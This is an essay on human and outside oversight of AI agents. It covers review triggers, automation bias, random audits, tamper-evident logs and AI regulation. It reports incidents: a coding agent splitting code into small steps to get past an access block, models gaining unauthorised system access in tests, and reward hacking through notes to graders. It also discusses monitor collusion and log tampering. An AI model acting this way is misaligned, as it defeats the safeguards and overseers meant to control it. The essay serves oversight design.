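Suppose an AI monitor reports that the agent at the benefits office now asks applicants for missing documents 60% of the time, down from 90% in March. Both figures may be right, but they don't show whether the change is wrong. Perhaps a manager decided that people were getting too many letters, or a new model version is harsher on people who struggle with forms. Advocates of human judgement argue that a person has to find out why the rate fell, decide whether the change is acceptable, and answer for that decision to the council and to the households that went without help.

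One reason to use human judgement is that there is often no correct answer to compare a system's decision with. Nobody automatically learns which families deserved help with the rent in the way that a hospital eventually learns which patients caught pneumonia. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to call a decision biased, one has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. In its example, a company buys hiring software from a provider that has its own statistical measure of fairness. The person overseeing the software at the company needn't accept that measure, because EU discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

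Another reason is responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. If the council decides hardship matters more than paperwork, the agent's decisions should change accordingly. Tracing means the behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could have influenced it, such as a manager who knew how the agent handled missing documents. Sending an alarm to a shared inbox is not enough to meet either condition.

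*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) argues that researchers have focused on the technical and organisational sides of oversight and neglected moral deliberation, which includes listening and weighing conflicting perspectives. A caseworker deliberates in this way when an applicant explains that her employer refuses to give her a payslip.

### Why people can't approve everything

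Having a caseworker approve every decision is the simplest way to put people in charge, but the office can't pay people to study 10,000 cases a week, so they would have to hurry. At 30 seconds per decision, the work would take 83 hours a week. Caseworkers would have time to do little more than click "approve", so every letter would have a human signature but involve hardly any human judgement.

Companies that run many agents face the same problem of scale. In *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), TechTarget predicts that businesses will soon deploy agents by the thousands and reports that experts don't always recommend having a person in the loop.

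Reviewing an AI system's decisions is also harder when the system performs well. Operators use AI systems only if they perform well, so errors are rare and difficult to spot, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains in its briefing for workshop participants. If 50 of the office's 10,000 decisions are seriously wrong, a caseworker will see 199 sound decisions for each bad one. The briefing also states that people can't increase the accuracy of AI systems at all. That is too sweeping, since reviewers do better in some conditions than in others, but it is a fair warning about routine approval.

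The same 83 hours would be enough for 166 half-hour reviews. That would be a better use of the time only if the office had a way to choose the right 166.

### What should trigger a review

A review trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that sends a case or the whole system to a human reviewer. The office could use seven of them:

| Trigger | Example at the benefits office | What it tends to miss |
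|---|---|---|
| Severity flag | A monitor marks a letter as a possible disclosure of medical details | Problems that nobody described to the monitor |
| Crossed rate | Denials to people who write in Spanish pass the agreed limit | Acts that are serious but rare |
| Unfamiliar pattern | The agent starts opening full bank statements | Unfairness that was just as common at approval |
| Irreversible action | The agent is about to post a letter to an address the applicant has fled | Many small harms that staff could each undo |
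| Complaint | A charity writes on behalf of a family | People who don't know they can complain, or are afraid to |
| Disagreement between monitors | A formal rule passes a denial that an AI model flags | Mistakes that both monitors make |
| Random sample | A program picks 75 cases a week by lot | Very rare problems |

An irreversible action needs human review before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that its monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions even when the monitor is on. At the office, staff can reverse most denials within a few weeks, but they can't recall a letter that a violent partner has opened.

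Complaints can supply facts that no trace contains. An applicant may know that the office lost her documents, while the trace shows only that they were missing. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of drift. If the agent's letters stopped mentioning the right to appeal, complaints might fall just as its decisions got worse.

When two monitors disagree, a reviewer may learn about the monitors as well as the case. Suppose a rule requires the agent to ask for any missing document before a denial. A case passes the rule because the agent sent a request, but an AI model flags it because the request was in a language the applicant can't read. The caseworker should overturn the denial, and someone should amend the rule.

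A flag, like a statistical alarm, is only a reason to investigate. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to halt further actions in a conversation after an automatic stop, avoid retrying automatically, and keep the relevant records. The person responsible for the task then compares what the agent did, including any changes it has already made, with what it was supposed to do.

### One case or the whole system

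A caseworker who overturns a denial helps one household, but that does not settle whether the agent has drifted. If it has, the caseworker may not have the authority to do anything about it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this authority in an example about hiring. An AI system transcribes what job applicants say and evaluates them, but it makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person dealing with an applicant can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess that applicant independently. The people who oversee the whole system can stop the evaluation module and warn their colleagues. Compliance staff can also stop it and suggest how to fix the unfairness. Each group reports what it finds to the others, so a problem noticed in one applicant's case can reach someone who can stop the module.

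The benefits office could divide its responses in a similar way:

| Response | After review of one case | After review of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Pay the grant and correct the agent's notes on the family | Rewrite the instruction that led to the denials |
| Pause | Hold one letter until a caseworker has read it | Send every denial of that type to staff, or switch the agent off |
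| Rollback | Restore a claim that the agent closed | Return to the previous model version, prompt or memory |
| Notice | Tell the applicant about the error | Write to everyone whom the fault may have affected |

A reviewer who finds a bad decision should always ask whether its cause could have affected anyone else. If the agent misread one smudged date, correcting the case may be enough. If the agent followed a new line in its prompt, every decision since that line was added is suspect, and the reviewer should escalate the case even if only one applicant has complained.

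Notifying the people harmed is hard because a change in a rate doesn't identify them. In the earlier example, weekly denials to the 1,000 applicants who write in a language other than English rose from 250 to 340. If that continued for six weeks, the agent made 2,040 such denials, of which about 540 were extra. Because the totals don't show which 540, the office would have to write to all 2,040 households and offer each a new decision, although most would probably have been denied anyway.

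Without spare caseworkers to take over, the office could avoid a full pause by letting the agent keep granting requests and send only its denials to staff. Staff would still receive 2,500 cases a week, so the office should limit the pause to the affected group or type of claim when it can.

### When a review is worth its cost

For a single case, the office can compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the case contains a real breach, *L* the harm that the office avoids if it catches the breach, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of the review. A review prevents harm only if a breach exists and the reviewer notices it, so its expected benefit is *p* × *L* × *r*. The office should review the case when

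*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* × *r*)

Suppose a half-hour review costs $20, a wrongful denial does $2,000 of avoidable harm, and reviewers catch 70% of the breaches in the cases they see. The threshold for *p* is then 20 / (2,000 × 0.7), or about 1.4%. Of the 140 cases flagged each week by the earlier monitor with 80% recall, 40 were breaches, so *p* is 29% for a flagged case and a review avoids an expected $400 of harm. For an unflagged case, *p* is only about 0.1%, and a review avoids about $1.40.

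If reviewers catch only 20% of breaches, the threshold rises to 20 / (2,000 × 0.2), or 5%. Less reliable reviewers should look at fewer cases because each review achieves less for the same $20. Raising the catch rate, *r*, from 0.2 to 0.7 would make every review worth three and a half times as much, so it is usually wiser to spend money on better training or more time per case than on more reviews.

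*L* is the harm that a review can still prevent, so it depends on when the review happens. If a caseworker catches a wrongful denial on Monday, *L* may be $2,000, but it is much lower once the family has lost its flat. For the letter to the violent partner, *L* is enormous before the letter is posted and close to zero afterwards.

The formula leaves out one cost. Reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. If they do this in 2% of sound cases, at an average cost of $500 each, the condition becomes

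*p* × 2,000 × 0.7 − (1 − *p*) × 500 × 0.02 > 20

and the threshold rises from 1.4% to 2.1%. If reviewers were much more prone to overturning good decisions, most reviews of low-risk cases would do harm.

Some people will object that nobody should assign a numerical value to a breach of someone's rights. An office can respect that by requiring review of certain cases whatever the formula gives, such as any letter to someone at risk of violence. It still has to divide limited hours among the remaining cases, and leaving one unread also implicitly places a value on the person concerned.

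Those hours are often the main constraint. Suppose the office has one reviewer, who works 37 hours a week, and three queues of flagged cases. *L* and review length differ between queues, and *r* is 0.7 for all three.

| Queue | Cases a week | *p* | *L* | Time per review | Harm avoided per review | Harm avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that may reveal private details | 20 | 10% | $4,000 | 15 minutes | $280 | $1,120 |
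| Denials that may lead to eviction | 30 | 20% | $6,000 | 1 hour | $840 | $840 |
| Denials of heating grants | 60 | 30% | $500 | 30 minutes | $105 | $210 |

Every case passes the basic test, but together they would take 65 hours. The reviewer should start with the queue where review avoids the most harm per hour. The letters take five hours and the possible evictions 30, which leaves two hours for four of the 60 heating cases. The heating queue comes last even though its flags are the most likely to be correct, so an office that ranked cases by a monitor's confidence alone would review it first and avoid less harm. The table also supports adding a second reviewer, because another hour of staff time costs $40 and would avoid $210 of harm.

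### How reliable reviewers are

All of this depends on *r*, and the research on people who check automated advice is discouraging. Its main finding is automation bias, which means that people tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when a caseworker confirms a denial because the agent recommended it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

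The effect can be very large. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. If the office's new caseworkers deferred to the agent as much as the least experienced radiologists did, *r* would be about 0.2, and the 5% threshold would apply.

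Reviewers who defer to a system can also adopt its unfairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which participants saw a risk score before making decisions. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions because they anchored on it. At the benefits office, an auditor might compare the agent's denials with those of caseworkers who had seen its recommendations, find close agreement, and wrongly take this as evidence that the agent was fair.

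People can err in the opposite direction. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A reviewer's habits can therefore change over months, as an agent's can, so an office that measured *r* only in March shouldn't rely on that figure in December.

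*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI systems at work. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules and may have to defend a decision at appeal could do better than a participant in an experiment, but could do worse with a backlog and a manager who counts closed cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

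An operator controls some of those conditions. The remedy that best fits the office is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The caseworker would read the application, record a decision, and only then see the agent's decision. This takes longer than checking the agent's answer, so it is feasible for 166 cases a week but not for 10,000.

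Explanations are a less dependable remedy for over-reliance, and can even increase it. They help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A fluent paragraph about why a family doesn't qualify may persuade the caseworker without helping them check the answer, whereas a link to the entry in the tax register lets them compare two numbers in a few seconds.

Giving reviewers help may not work either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in two studies that it is hard to meaningfully assist people judging the output of an AI system they know is usually right.

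How an organisation treats its reviewers matters as much as the interface they use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may overrule the system, train on cases where it was wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overruling it should also not harm their careers. An office that rewards staff for cases closed per hour penalises overruling, because confirming a denial takes one click, while reversing it takes a new calculation and a letter.

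The office can measure *r* by mixing known errors into its reviewers' normal work, with the final step blocked so that nobody receives a wrong letter. If the reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. That is precise enough for the formula, since the threshold would lie between 1.2% and 1.8%. The planted errors should resemble ones the agent makes, because reviewers will catch nearly all absurd ones.

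### Why some reviews should be random

The formula would never select an ordinary unflagged case, because a $20 review avoids about $1.40 of expected harm. But that figure is reliable only if the office knows how many bad cases its monitors miss. If a monitor misses an entire category of breach, the office will set *p* near zero for those cases, so it will never review them or discover its mistake.

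A random sample avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. At 75 cases a week, a full-time reviewer would complete 300 in four weeks. If none contains a breach, the upper limit on the breach rate is 1% (three divided by 300), because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean cases only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 10,000 decisions a week, a 1% breach rate would affect 100 people each week.

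That assumes a reviewer who catches every breach. A reviewer who catches 70% of breaches would be just as likely to find nothing in 300 cases if the true rate were 1.4%, or about 140 people a week. For one who catches 20%, the rate is 5%, or about 500 people. A report of no breaches in 300 cases is therefore weak evidence unless the office also reports how often its reviewers catch breaches.

The sample is still worth its cost. Reviewing 300 cases costs $6,000. An unnoticed fault that harmed 100 people a week would do $200,000 of damage a week, and a perfect reviewer would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one example in the sample. Even if finding it led the office to stop the fault only one week sooner, the sample would pay for itself with anything above about a 3% chance that such a fault existed.

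The office should set aside time in advance for reviewing the random sample. If reviewers turn to random cases only after clearing the flagged queues, they will skip the random ones in busy weeks, when a new fault may have created the extra work. The office should also mix random cases with flagged ones and hide which is which, because a caseworker who knows that a case was chosen at random may expect it to be fine and read it less carefully.

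A sample drawn evenly from all applicants will include few people from small groups. Only about 30 of the 300 cases would come from the 1,000 people who write in a language other than English. Even if none of those 30 showed a breach, the group's breach rate could still be nearly 10%. The office can draw extra cases from that group, provided it gives each of the group's cases less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

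### How OpenAI sends coding-agent runs to people

OpenAI relies mainly on severity flags to monitor its own coding agents, using a system it described in March 2026. These agents can reach some internal systems, including code and documentation for the company's safeguards. After a session ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor does this within 30 minutes, gives any suspicious session a category and a severity level, and alerts the staff who investigate. People see only the sessions that appear problematic, which also limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

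Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. If there were 20 million runs in total, the monitor raised a moderate alert about once every 20,000 runs. At that rate, the benefits office would have one case every two weeks, so a caseworker could spend a whole day on each.

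One of the investigations led to a change in the system. An agent that met an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around it, including splitting suspicious code into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, before eventually switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

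The number of alerts doesn't show how many cases OpenAI's monitor missed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, and others besides, which is encouraging, but employees probably notice the more obvious cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on ordinary work. Random sampling would help only a little at this scale, because people would have to read about 60,000 unflagged runs and find nothing wrong to be confident that the monitor missed no more than 1,000 cases in 20 million runs. Planted errors and simulated attacks are more practical tests, although they may be easier to catch than real cases. The monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

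OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports outside evaluators' estimates that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models.

Critics also object to using OpenAI's latest model as the monitor, because if it were scheming, it would have no reason to report itself. The OpenAI researcher who announced the system agreed that a monitor might collude with the agent it watches, and that OpenAI needs to measure this. But he thought using the most capable models still made sense for now, because the main problem so far has been agents that are too eager to complete their tasks, rather than agents with aims of their own. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older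 models, read each run.

This is a reasonable answer for the behaviour OpenAI has observed. An overeager agent has no obvious reason to want its successor or another copy of itself to cover for it. The answer is weaker for scheming, because the evidence that scheming is rare comes largely from the monitors. Older models from the same company may share some of the same flaws, so a monitor from a different developer would be a better check. Having people read randomly chosen runs would be better still, if they can follow what the agent did.

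OpenAI has since put more automation between the agent and the human reviewer. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before a human response: probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Each layer can spare people false alarms, but it can also discard a real problem before anyone sees it. The office would therefore need to draw its random sample from cases each layer dismissed as well as cases no layer flagged.

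### What Anthropic's reviewers caught and dismissed

In February 2026, an unfamiliar pattern led Anthropic to roll back part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned this from training tasks whose instructions did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats both as signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

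Each note to a reviewer is harmless on its own, and someone judging one reply at a time might have dismissed it as a quirk. The notes mattered because they appeared where they made no sense, which suggested that the model was writing for whoever would grade it. The rollback set Anthropic back only three days because it had kept an earlier version. The benefits office could also keep earlier versions of its prompts and the agent's memory, but it would depend on its provider to keep the old model available.

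By the spring, Anthropic's staff were building training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment that the automated checks flagged, and faults were arriving faster than people could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and allowed them back only after repairs.

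Reading flagged environments one at a time had stopped working, and Anthropic had to stop the flow of environments to catch up. An operator could plan for this by setting a queue length that triggers a review of the whole system. For example, if the office's backlog of flagged cases passed two weeks, the office could hold all changes to the agent's prompt and model until staff had cleared the backlog.

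Anthropic paused work again after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most have restarted, but some are waiting for a person to review them. OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks after unreleased models showed signs of misalignment, according to a report by the journalist Alex Heath quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

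Human reviewers were also a weak point. Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct flags from the automated monitors as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make the flags more precise. More precise flags could also give reviewers fewer reasons to distrust them.

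The threshold formula can also be used to decide whether dismissed flags need a second check. Suppose the office's monitor flags 140 cases a week, of which 40 are bad, and the first reviewer catches 28 of those 40 and correctly clears the other 100. The dismissed pile then contains 112 cases, of which 12, or about 11%, are bad. That is far above the 1.4% threshold, so the office should have a second person check every dismissed flag. If the second reviewer also catches 70% of the bad cases, and doesn't simply repeat the first one's mistakes, about eight more households will get the right decision each week, for $2,240 of staff time. In practice, a case that fooled one caseworker is more likely to fool another, but even catching two of the 12 would avoid more harm than the check costs. The second reviewer is more likely to catch what the first one missed if the first verdict stays hidden until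 the second review is finished.

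## The case for outside auditors and legal duties to keep records

A second reviewer helps only if the people who run the benefits office want to know what the first one missed, and they have reasons not to. Suppose the average grant is $600. If denials rise from 25% to 27%, the office pays out $120,000 less each week, and a manager who is over budget may not want to find out why. If the office does look and finds a fault, it has to write to thousands of households, pay claims it had refused and explain itself to the council. Old prompts and traces could also become evidence against it in court, which is a reason to delete them early. Even honest managers can fail to investigate when they are busy and investigating is optional.

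Advocates of outside audit argue that an operator shouldn't be the only one to decide what to examine, keep and publish. Recent events at Anthropic give them some support. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter that the company hadn't released the logs he had requested about its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. He added that without those logs, nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurances about its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the earliest case known at that point went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

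Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to find a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Staff noticed them only while assembling material for the evaluation group METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### From flight recorders to a standards board

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store timestamped data on what the machine sensed and its internal state, so that investigators could work out why it had hurt someone. Winfield and Jirotka also borrowed the idea of independent investigation from aviation. Flight recorders have made flying safer because independent bodies examine them after serious accidents and publish what they find, and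 the recorders would do much less if only the airline could open them.

The comparison with aviation is limited, though, because a plane crash is obvious, while 200 extra denials a week may go unnoticed. If investigators checked the records only after a known accident, they would miss most ethical drift.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit that doesn't wait for an accident, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A company's own auditors carry it out before release, in five stages:

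1. Scoping: decide which principles apply and whom the system could harm.
2. Mapping: find out who built each part and who has a stake in it.
3. Artifact collection: gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the data and the model.
4. Testing: try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: compare the results with the principles, and decide whether to release the system, repair it or abandon it.

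Raji and colleagues designed their audit for insiders because outsiders often see only a finished system's outputs, while insiders can examine the training data and stop a launch. They meant internal audits to complement outside ones. But insiders share their employer's interests, and a company can publish a favourable internal audit and withhold a critical one.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that internal audit "easily becomes safety-washing", and that outside audit is better only if it follows credible standards. They don't think a fixed standard would stay credible for long. Within a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then gained the ability to read images and later to generate them, so a standard written for the original product would soon have missed most of what mattered. A published test can also leak into a model's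 training data.

They therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising the rules for how auditors work. The board would have auditors examine both a company's finished product and how it builds and changes its systems, much as drug inspectors visit the factory. The audits would also cover safety culture. In US aviation assessments, employees already answer questions about how important safety is in their work.

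Manheim and colleagues explain persuasively why static checklists fail, but their alternative is still only a proposal. They warn that in other industries, companies can capture the bodies that set standards. A board that revised its rules every few months would also give lobbyists a chance to influence each revision.

### Making a record hard to alter

An auditor who arrives in December needs to know that nobody rewrote the traces from March. This can be checked with little computation by using a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

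To protect a log, the office calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the one before:

H(*n*) = hash( H(*n* − 1) joined to entry *n* )

Every hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. If someone changes a denial from March into a referral, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The chain alone can't stop a dishonest administrator from changing the March entry and recalculating all the later hashes, which a laptop could do for a year's decisions in minutes. So the office also has to send the latest hash every night to someone outside its control, such as the city's auditor. The administrator can't change that copy, and the rewritten chain won't match it. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of linking in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), and their company later printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, where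 nobody could replace it unnoticed.

| What someone does | Would the auditor notice? |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes an entry from March | Yes, because the hashes no longer match |
| Rewrites the whole chain from March onwards | Yes, if someone outside holds a copy of a later hash |
| Edits an entry before that night's hash goes out | No |
| Runs the agent without logging it | No |
| Logs a false reason for a denial | No |

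A matching chain proves that the entries and their order haven't changed since the outside copy was made, but not that the entries were true or the log was complete.

An auditor can check that a log is complete only by comparing it with records that somebody else holds. If the bank and the letter-printing company together processed 10,000 grants, denials and referrals in a week, and the log contains 9,940, the auditor should ask about the other 60. Applicants could help with this check if the office gave each one a receipt with a case number and hash. A slightly different arrangement would let anyone check that a case is in the log without seeing other people's cases. The office would hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remained. To prove that an entry is among 10,000, it would have to supply only 14 other hashes.

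The agent could also tamper with the log. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. He argues that operators should still treat the systems that record and display traces as security-critical infrastructure, because a log is little use if the agent can alter it. At the benefits office, a separate program should write the log, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit it or switch it off.

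### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties on these matters. It treats a system that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk, so it would cover the agent if the office were in the EU. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that built its own agent on a rented model would probably be both.

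| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life | Provider |
| 19 and 26(6) | Keep the logs under one's control for a suitable period, and at least six months | Both |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias | Provider |
| 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Deployer |
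| 26(5) | Monitor the system in use; if it may present a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend it | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan | Provider |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Provider |

The Article 73 deadline shortens to ten days if someone dies, and to two days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the agent had begun to discriminate unlawfully against applicants with foreign names, the city might have to report it, even though no single denial looked like an accident.

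These duties were to apply to listed uses such as benefits from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Transitional rules apply to systems already in use.

Even then, the Act will leave large gaps in monitoring for drift. Article 12 describes the purposes of logging but doesn't list the fields a benefits agent must record, so an office could arguably comply without storing its full prompts. Nor does it require a hash chain. Above all, Article 43 lets the provider of a benefits system check its own compliance. The authorities can demand the logs under Article 21, but unless they do, no outsider has to look at them.

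An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models to have independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to a city that rents their models.

New York City's experience suggests that the wording of an audit law matters a lot. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit by an independent auditor. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law lets employers judge whether their tools influence decisions enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer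 ignored the law or decided that it didn't apply.

A proposal for US federal agencies in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) would leave less to the operator's judgement. Caputo reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system behind an official action, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update changes a system so much that the agency is in effect amending a rule and must follow the legal process for doing so. Courts would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

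The benefits office could use the dossier to state its drift thresholds in advance. It could write that it will treat an update as a change of policy if the new version decides more than five of its 200 probe applications differently from the old one, beyond the usual variation, or if adjusted denials rise by more than 200 a week. A family could then cite a threshold that the office chose before it knew the result. However, a provider may retire the old model before a public consultation ends, so the office would need an interim rule for that case, such as sending staff every denial on which the two versions disagree.

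### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. A longer internal version included material that the public didn't see. In October, METR gave its opinion of the report's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

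METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They assessed Anthropic's account of its evidence and did not search the traces themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A rating that depends on the models' limited capabilities could go out of date with the next model, even if Anthropic's safeguards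 stayed the same.

After reading examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders the unpublished version. The public still has to take METR's word for what the examples contained.

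METR had much better access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

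An outsider can also catch a difference in emphasis between what a company tells the public and what it writes internally. In August, Anthropic's public report stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the internal version called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public description was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

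Anthropic has also agreed to an independent review by METR of the cybersecurity incidents, and Casar asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. METR doesn't appear to have published that review by early December 2026, though in August it published an investigation of an OpenAI incident involving the company Hugging Face.

### Privacy and how long to keep traces

The strongest objection to keeping traces is the privacy of the people they describe. An application for rent help can contain bank statements, a diagnosis and the address of a women's refuge. The applicant provided these to get help with the rent, and may not want an auditor to read them two years later. A thief or a curious employee could read them too. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and it overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period where the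 two conflict.

If the text of a trace takes up 100 kilobytes, a year of the office's decisions fits in 52 gigabytes, so storage is no obstacle. The office has to weigh the harm of keeping traces against the harm of being unable to look back. In the earlier example, denials rose gradually by eight points over 80 weeks. If the office deletes traces after 26 weeks, a comparison with the oldest surviving ones will show a rise of only 2.6 points. Old weekly totals would show the full rise without containing anyone's personal details, but they wouldn't show whether the agent had started to ask for more bank statements unless someone had counted those requests at the time.

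One response is to monitor traces as they arrive and keep none of them. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This protects customers well against leaks, but it has a serious drawback for detecting ethical drift, because nobody can later search the traces for a problem the monitor wasn't looking for or run a better monitor on them.

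The benefits office could keep different parts of a trace for different periods:

- Attachments, such as bank statements: until the deadline for appeals has passed.
- The rest of the trace, with names and addresses replaced by codes: two years.
- A random sample of 1,000 traces from the approval period, with identifying details removed: as long as the agent is in use.
- Prompts, model versions, weekly totals and hashes: permanently, since they needn't identify anyone.

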